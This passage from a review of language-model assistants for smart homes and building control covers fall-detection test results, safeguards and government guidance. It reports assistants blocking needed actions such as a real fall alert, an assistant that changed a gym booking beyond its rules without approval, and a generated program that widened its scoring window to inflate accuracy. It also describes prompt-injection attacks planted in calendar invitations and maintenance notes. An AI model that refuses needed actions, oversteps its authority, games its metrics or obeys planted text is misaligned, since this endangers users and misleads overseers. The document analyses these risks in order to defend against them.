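| Audio-visual model with scene description | 1 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
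| Audio-visual model with transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Three votes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Three specialists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Arbitration | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The detectors' row is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run any detectors. They wrote down what a conventional detector would do in each scene, and since every scene contained a cue that would trigger a simple rule, the detectors were bound to act in all 17 clips. The row shows which mistakes keyword and pose rules can make, but not how often commercial products make them. It also shows that mistaking a television for the owner is an older problem that language models still have.

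The models also fail to act when they should. Eight of the nine configurations carried out none of the three needed actions, and the ninth, arbitration, carried out one. The paper states that all nine missed the real fall. But it also states that no configuration completed any needed action, which contradicts its own results for arbitration, so it is safest to conclude only that at least eight missed the fall.

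"Missed" covers two responses. The vision model blocked the alert, while the basic audio-visual model asked the user, which is much better if the person can still answer. But the audio-visual model asked about nearly everything. When Zhang and colleagues ran one audio-visual configuration with five random seeds, its decision changed in 16 of the 17 clips, so the questions weren't a response to ambiguity in those scenes. The test software also treated any unreadable output as a decision to ask, which may have added to the number of questions.

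Giving the vision model a transcript of the speech made it act wrongly in four clips instead of none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the transcripts. Another possible reason is that a transcript removes the clues to who is speaking, so a line from a film looks like an order from the owner. Showing the model more video frames didn't recover the missed actions either. The extra frames raised the response time from 4.9 to 8.6 seconds and, at the higher settings, made the model act wrongly in a clip where it had been right.

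### Why never acting scores 82%

Accuracy favors inaction in this test because blocking is the correct response in 14 of the 17 clips. A program that ignores the video and always blocks would score 82.4%. The three specialists got exactly this score, the best of any configuration, by blocking everything, including the alert for the real fall.

Zhang and colleagues therefore report two rates instead of one:

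unsafe-execution rate = wrong actions / scenes that need no action

safe-completion rate = needed actions carried out / scenes that need action

The program that always blocks scores 0% on both. It never does anything dangerous and never does anything useful.

Even these rates are rough, because there were so few scenes. If the 14 no-action clips were a random sample of such moments, a model that acted wrongly in none of them could still do so up to 19% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that took none of the three needed actions could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Pooling the nine configurations adds little certainty, because they all saw the same clips and several used the same model. The models were also open and fairly small, with seven billion parameters in the audio-visual model and 30 billion in the vision model. Better models would probably refuse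 less, but the vision model already needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, too much to run all day in a home.

The detectors were right in three clips and the vision model in 13 others, so a selector that always picked the right one of the two would get 16 out of 17 clips right (94.1%). Zhang and colleagues did not build this selector, and they call the figure an upper bound.

The 94.1% that a perfect selector would score is a very loose upper bound. In these clips the detectors always acted and the vision model never did, so choosing between them is the same as deciding whether to act, which is the problem the assistant was supposed to solve. A perfect selector would score 100% if it chose between two programs that ignore the scene, one that always acts and one that always blocks. The 94.1% is therefore no evidence that the two methods usefully complement each other.

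The paper's more concrete proposal is to detect falls with a sensitive physical sensor and use a model to filter out false alarms. The sensor is sensible, but the vision model blocked the alert for the real fall no matter how many frames it was given, so using it as the filter would have cancelled the genuine alarm.

### Three safeguards and what they cost users

The calendar attack and the television scenes require similar safeguards, because in both the assistant acts on words its owner didn't give as a command.

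| Safeguard | Planted invitation to open a window | Television speech about the lights | Burden on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation before acting | Works if the owner understands the question | Works if someone is there to answer | An extra exchange for each action |
| Limits on devices | Works only if windows are excluded | Works only if lights are excluded | Excluded devices need another app |
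| Rejection of impossible commands | No effect, because the window exists | No effect, because the lights exist | Some valid commands fail |

**Rejection of impossible commands.** When someone mentions a device that isn't there, a model may operate a similar one instead. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an existing assistant to adjust the dehumidifiers in a store room that had none, and it adjusted the one in the study. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues have a model compare each request with a list of the home's devices. Ordinary code then checks that the room exists, that the device is in it and that the device can do what the command requires.

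On single commands in simulated homes, the new system rejected 87% of impossible commands, compared with 14% for a plain model, but correctly carried out only 50% of valid ones, compared with 67%. If both kinds of error count equally, the new system does better only when more than about 18% of single commands are impossible. In the benchmark, 38.6% of all instructions were impossible. In a household that knows its own devices, the share would probably be well below 18%, and the new system would perform worse than the plain model.

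In a separate test of 50 tasks, the system completed 71% of the clear ones without needless questions, compared with 43% for the earlier assistant SAGE. Both systems asked for clarification in 75% of the ambiguous ones. So checking the state of the home can spare users some questions. For example, if one of two bedroom lamps is already on, "turn on the lamp" can only mean the other.

None of these checks verifies who gave the command. An instruction to open a real window would pass all of them even if it came from a stranger's invitation.

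**Limits on devices.** Google had already limited Gemini's control of home devices before the calendar attack. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quotes the November 2024 rules, which barred Gemini from some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. The list didn't include windows, although a burglar can enter through an open one. A list of forbidden devices fails when its author overlooks one, as happened with the lists of forbidden SQL.

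According to Google's current help page, Gemini still can't unlock doors or perform any security action that needs a PIN. But when an owner connects Google Home to the Gemini app, Gemini gets access to every device in the account, including those added later. Limiting access to devices the owner has approved would be safer, though it would add a little work with each new purchase.

Limiting which devices an assistant can control doesn't affect how people use it for lights, but it makes the excluded devices much less convenient to use. In a Google forum thread titled *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell asked why Gemini on a watch wouldn't open a garage door. A Google representative suggested using the phone app or going back to Google Assistant, which could still open it. The option to go back to Google Assistant ends in August 2027 for speakers and displays.

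The assistant can ask the user to confirm each action. This covers every device, but people tire of answering, as the engineer in the industrial demonstration did. A household that gives 30 commands a day would answer about 900 questions a month, nearly all of them about things it had just requested.

Nassi and colleagues suggest asking the user for confirmation less often. The software could ask only if the assistant has read outside material during the conversation, which would have caught the calendar attack without interrupting most requests to control lights. Or it could generate the response twice, with and without the outside material, and ask only if the results differ. This would produce fewer questions but roughly double the computation. They also propose a countdown with a cancel button and a way to undo each action. These cause little inconvenience, but they don't help when the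 owner is out or isn't looking at the screen.

None of these triggers would detect speech from a television, because the microphone doesn't mark it as outside material. The assistant would need some other way to identify the speaker, such as recognising their voice.

The SafeBreach attack also shows that a confirmation does not protect the user if the attacker can influence how the question reaches them. Fixed code should write the question, name the device and the action, and accept only an answer to that question. A button on the owner's phone would be harder to subvert than a spoken "yes", but it would defeat much of the purpose of a voice assistant, so it makes sense to reserve it for windows, ovens and heaters.

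### How sure an assistant should be before it acts

One level of caution can't suit both a fall alarm and a window. Let p be the probability that the action is right, W the harm of acting wrongly and M the harm of failing to act when needed. Acting does less expected harm if

p > W / (W + M)

As an invented example, if missing a fall is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a fall exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If opening a window by mistake is 50 times as bad as wrongly leaving it shut, the assistant should be at least 98% sure before opening it. For a lamp, the two errors are about equally harmful, so 50% is enough. The models in *PromptShield Home* had no such thresholds, and Zhang and colleagues gave every error in a given column the same weight.

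The same reasoning applies when nobody answers the assistant's question. If the assistant asks whether to open a window and hears nothing, the window should stay shut. If it asks someone on the floor whether they are all right and hears nothing, the software should raise the alarm after a short wait. A prankster could exploit that rule to cause false alarms, but that risk is acceptable. The alarm should also have its own sensor and connection, since Google describes Gemini's home controls as "for convenience only" and warns owners not to rely on them where a failure could injure someone.

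## Proposed rules for language models in building and industrial control

Google warns against relying on Gemini where a failure could injure someone, and government agencies have issued comparable guidance for industry. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that control physical processes.

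### What the agencies advise about safety decisions

The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand AI and its risks, and train staff to check its output.
2. Ask whether AI suits the task or an established tool would do, and protect the data it uses.
3. Assign responsibility for the system, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. Keep people responsible for safety, monitor the system and prepare for it to fail.

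The most direct statement about language models is in a table of risks, outside these principles. CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible information that operators then act on.

The agencies define safety as physical safety, so the sentence covers smoke extraction or a boiler's emergency cut-out but not the temperature of an ordinary office. For other equipment, their milder rule is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They expect language models to work mostly in business networks, on data exported from the control network, and simpler predictive models to run closer to the machines.

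The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, and its examples include dams, wastewater plants and traffic control, so a facility manager in an office block has to adapt it. The agencies name prompt injection as a risk but offer little defence against it beyond inspecting prompts and outputs.

### Later guidance and binding law

The agencies don't appear to have revised the guidance in 2026, as its version history lists only the original of 3 December 2025. Several of them have published further guidance, though. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced a guide to AI agents written with Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies and the US National Security Agency. The guide, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. It also recommends starting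 with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm summary *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (A&O Shearman). In October, US agencies listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

The December guidance is also voluntary and leaves existing legal duties in place. Some of those duties cover parts of a building assistant, although legislators didn't write them with such assistants in mind. Kerr-Shaw, Ridgway and colleagues (2025), in *US and UK Issue Joint Cybersecurity Guidance for Operational Technology Systems*, point to the EU's NIS2 Directive, which requires larger organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health care, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The directive could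 cover a hospital's heating plant because it covers the hospital, but it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary office block.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software, most of which are due to apply from December 2027. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in, for example, the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant that can only adjust office temperatures would probably fall outside that category.

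Privacy law is the most likely to affect the manager's system. In their review of language models for heating and ventilation, Neubauer and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers presence detection, thermal images and records of people's comfort preferences. Three of the seven occupant comfort studies they reviewed used models hosted by outside companies. They state in one table that regulated occupant data can't leave the building's own systems. That is stricter than the GDPR, which allows outside processing under conditions such as a suitable contract, though some owners' own rules forbid it.

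### What the heating and ventilation review supports

Neubauer and colleagues searched one index of scientific literature and kept 66 of the 142 records it returned. Nearly half of the studies (32) concern computer models of a building's energy use, which engineers need for design and renovation. Only 15 concern control, and 12 of those tested their systems purely in simulation.

The reviewers classed three studies as near-term, meaning that the system works in its intended role but needs more field testing or development. They classed the other 63 as research only. Two of the near-term studies report the same experiment, Office-in-the-Loop. The third describes software that converts mixed building documents into a form models can search, and two of the reviewers co-wrote that study. The reviewers disclose this and say they applied the same criteria to it, but one person classified every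 study without an independent check. The review also leaves out preprints and vendors' reports, which may describe better systems as well as failed trials.

From this evidence, the reviewers defend five limited roles for supervised trials:

- tidying up the inconsistent names of sensors and settings
- answering staff questions from manuals and other documents
- helping engineers build energy models
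- explaining a conventional controller's decisions and suggesting adjustments
- training technicians and explaining procedures

The practical advice describes the fourth role as ready for a supervised trial, but a table in the appendix marks it "validate first". The more cautious rating seems right, because the evidence for one of the main examples comes from a simulated week.

The list doesn't include free-form questions about sensor data, which are the manager's main use. One pilot let people ask about a building's sensor data in everyday language, but the reviewers classed it as research only because its model could take in just 4,000 tokens at a time. Current models accept far more, so that objection no longer holds, but their answers can still be wrong.

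For any near-term role, the reviewers set out a minimum package of six requirements:

1. The model bases its answers on trusted documents, metadata or logs.
2. A person reviews any output that could affect safety before anyone carries it out.
3. Fixed safety limits sit outside the model.
4. A fallback controller or manual override works without the model.
5. The system logs prompts, sources, outputs and overrides.
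6. The operator tests the specific task on real building data first.

The package has no item on prompt injection. Elsewhere, the reviewers call for checking where input comes from and what the model produces. An operator should add both checks, since even trusted records can contain planted text.

### Applying both proposals to one building

Suppose the manager asks why a third-floor meeting room is too warm, and the assistant suggests lowering its setpoint from 24 to 21°C between two and four o'clock.

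The assistant needs temperature readings to answer. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent connection into it. The building's server could send readings every few minutes to a separate database, which the assistant would query through a restricted login with the usual time limits. The data would be a few minutes old, but that delay hardly matters for a question about a warm room.

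The agencies want operators to prioritize protecting network diagrams, equipment inventories and descriptions of control sequences, because these stay valuable to attackers. But an assistant that explains why a room is warm needs some of these documents, which makes them harder to restrict. The operator could run the model on the building's own computers, but the reviewers found no study that evaluated this under real data rules. A simpler compromise is to supply manuals and control sequences for the heating equipment and leave out network diagrams and anything about doors or alarms.

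The possible harm determines what the model may propose. Neubauer and colleagues distinguish four levels of responsibility: the model advises, drafts something for review, acts alone where the stakes are low, or acts alone where they are high. They treat comfort setpoints as low-stakes, and emergency ventilation and equipment sequencing as high-stakes. But the stakes of the same command can vary by room, since a three-degree change that causes a complaint in a meeting room can ruin the stock in a vaccine store. The operator should therefore specify the rooms, as well as the types of command, for which the model may make proposals.

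Some limits belong in the controller, where they apply to every command, including one from an intruder on the network. The controller could refuse office setpoints outside 19 to 25°C, keep ventilation above a minimum and ignore a second change to the same room within 15 minutes. These limits should be part of the controller's program, since an intruder can often rewrite an ordinary BACnet setting. Including them in the model's prompt is still useful because the model will propose fewer changes that the controller refuses, but the reviewers say a prompt can't enforce a physical limit.

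The manager then approves or rejects the change. The approval has to be specific, as an Australian incident shows. ASD (2026), the directorate that runs Australia's cyber security centre, discusses a report that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Similarly, approving "make the meeting room cooler" might also make the office next door stuffy. The approval screen should name the room, the new temperature, the times and any other rooms affected, and the connector should send exactly that command without calling the model again.

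"Human in the loop" can also describe systems in which people don't approve the model's actions beforehand. In Office-in-the-Loop, the model issued the setpoints, yet the reviewers describe the system as human-in-the-loop and count the occupants' feedback as a safeguard. An occupant who complains of the cold can correct a bad setpoint only after it has taken effect. That may be acceptable for an office, but not for the vaccine store.

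The log should record the question, the sources the model read, its proposal, the approver's name and the controller's response. The agencies add that the AI system should appear in logs under its own identity, separate from any person or ordinary machine. In the database deletion that Ma and colleagues demonstrated, a separate identity would have pointed investigators to the model. A log of questions about occupied rooms can be personal data, so the operator also has to limit who reads it and how long it is kept.

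### When the model is unavailable

Every change a language model initiates should have an expiry time stored in the controller or the building's server, after which the normal schedule resumes. On many BACnet devices, a command stays in force until something withdraws it. If a model sets a meeting room to 21°C and is supposed to restore 24°C at four o'clock, an outage at the model's provider before then could leave the room at 21°C all night.

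A model can also keep answering but answer badly. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation, such as when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety standard. In this building, the server could stop accepting proposals after the controller refuses three in a row. Slow answers matter less. One system in the review took about two seconds per step to control a chiller, which is fine for decisions made every few minutes but too slow for fast control loops.

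The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment without it. Operators should therefore keep the ordinary dashboard in service and make sure someone still knows how to use it. Before buying a product, they can ask whether it works without a constant internet connection and whether staff can switch off its AI features.

### How much of this anyone has tested

Most of these rules are engineering judgement. The table gives the closest evidence in the two documents.

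| Rule | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Base answers on trusted documents | Lab test: a chiller assistant with improved document retrieval invented 31.2% less than one with standard retrieval |
| Test on the building's own data | Indirect: a fault detector with nearly 100% accuracy on one type of equipment needed retraining for others |
| Keep physical limits outside the model | Simulation only |
| Have a person approve changes | No figures on how often people catch a bad proposal |
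| Keep a fallback that works without the model | No field test |
| Push data out of the control network | No test, but the benefit follows from how networks work |
| Give the AI its own identity in logs | No test |

The chiller result compares two ways of retrieving documents, so it doesn't show how much retrieval itself helps. The reviewers write that no current prototype has enforced limits, a fixed fallback controller or independent sensors to monitor it, though they cite one design with enforced limits and another with a defined fallback as early steps.

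The lack of published tests matters more for some rules than others. An operator can check the fallback in an afternoon by disconnecting the model and watching how the building responds. Human approval most needs research, because both proposals depend on it and it can fail without anyone noticing. A useful experiment would mix known bad proposed actions into a week of good ones and count how many of the bad ones operators approve.

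### The case for approved templates

The rules above let the model write any query its login permits. A stricter design allows only approved templates. For example, an engineer writes and tests a query for the highest temperature in each room, with slots for the floor, the dates and the limit. When the manager asks about warm rooms, the model returns only the template's name and the values, such as floor 3, yesterday and 26°C. Ordinary code then checks the values and runs the query.

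Having the model choose a query template and fill in its slots restores most of the security of a dashboard. The engineer can measure in advance how much computation each query needs, provided the slots have limits, since a ten-year date range can make a small query large. Planted text can make the model choose the wrong template or value, but can't make it write a new query. The manager can also check the choice without reading SQL, because the screen can show "highest reading per room, floor 3, yesterday, above 26°C" next to the answer. The agencies' advice to try established tools first supports this approach.

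The objection to templates is that they remove much of the reason for having a language model. The manager turned to the assistant because no prepared screen answered the question. With forty templates, the assistant is just a more convenient menu for forty reports, and it can't answer whether rooms near the lifts warm up faster on busy days. Worse, the model may pick the nearest template and answer a different question.

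The strength of this objection depends on how many useful questions fall outside the templates, which nobody seems to have measured in a working building. The IoT-SQL benchmark can't settle this, because its few templates show how many variations a template can cover, not what managers want to know. An operator could find out by logging for a month every question the templates can't answer and having an engineer write templates for the common ones.

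### Generated programs that people can inspect

Another option still allows open-ended questions, but the model's code goes to a person before it is used. *AutoIOT* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a program for processing sensor data. The user describes the task, and the model looks up background on the web, outlines a method, writes the code in parts and joins them. The software runs the program on sample data, returns the results and any errors to the model, and repeats this for about five rounds. The user receives a documented Python program that runs locally.

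The researchers tested the system on detecting heartbeats and recognising human activities. With GPT-4, now an old model, the heartbeat program was more accurate than two of five established algorithms. For activities measured by motion sensors, the program did better than two simple neural networks and worse than three more sophisticated ones. On the heartbeat task, the system took 25 minutes and used 8 megabytes of network traffic, compared with more than 50 megabytes for sending the sensor data to a model.

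The design has security advantages that Shen and colleagues don't discuss. No model reads the data once the program is finished, so instructions planted in a maintenance note won't reach a model. The program also keeps working during a model outage. The risk arises earlier, while the model is writing the program, because the prompt includes web pages that could contain planted instructions. The researchers write that only the user's requirements go to the cloud model, but in their design the model also receives the program's output and error messages, which can contain sensor values.

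The researchers caught a real problem by inspecting the code. When they had asked for better accuracy, the program had widened the time window within which a detected heartbeat counted as correct, which raised the score but also increased false detections. A building program told to reduce false alarms might likewise raise the alarm limit, and someone would have to notice the change.

But the people who noticed were experts in the field. In the study's 20-user trial, the 15 non-experts rated the code and documentation as more readable than the 5 experts did. The trial didn't test whether either group could find a fault. A facility manager who can't check a ten-line SQL query is unlikely to check a much longer Python program. The program can also open files and use the network unless the operator restricts it.

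Inspection is therefore worth the time mainly for programs that run many times. An engineer could justify spending an hour checking a program that produces a weekly energy report for a year, but not one that answers a single question about yesterday. For one-off questions that no template covers, a free-form query on a separate copy of the data is reasonable, as long as the copy leaves out personal and security records and the answer can't trigger an action.

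The objection to templates is much weaker for commands than for questions. A manager may have hundreds of different questions but needs only a few kinds of change, such as a new temperature for a listed room or a longer ventilation period for an evening event. An operator can therefore restrict commands to templates with almost no loss of function.
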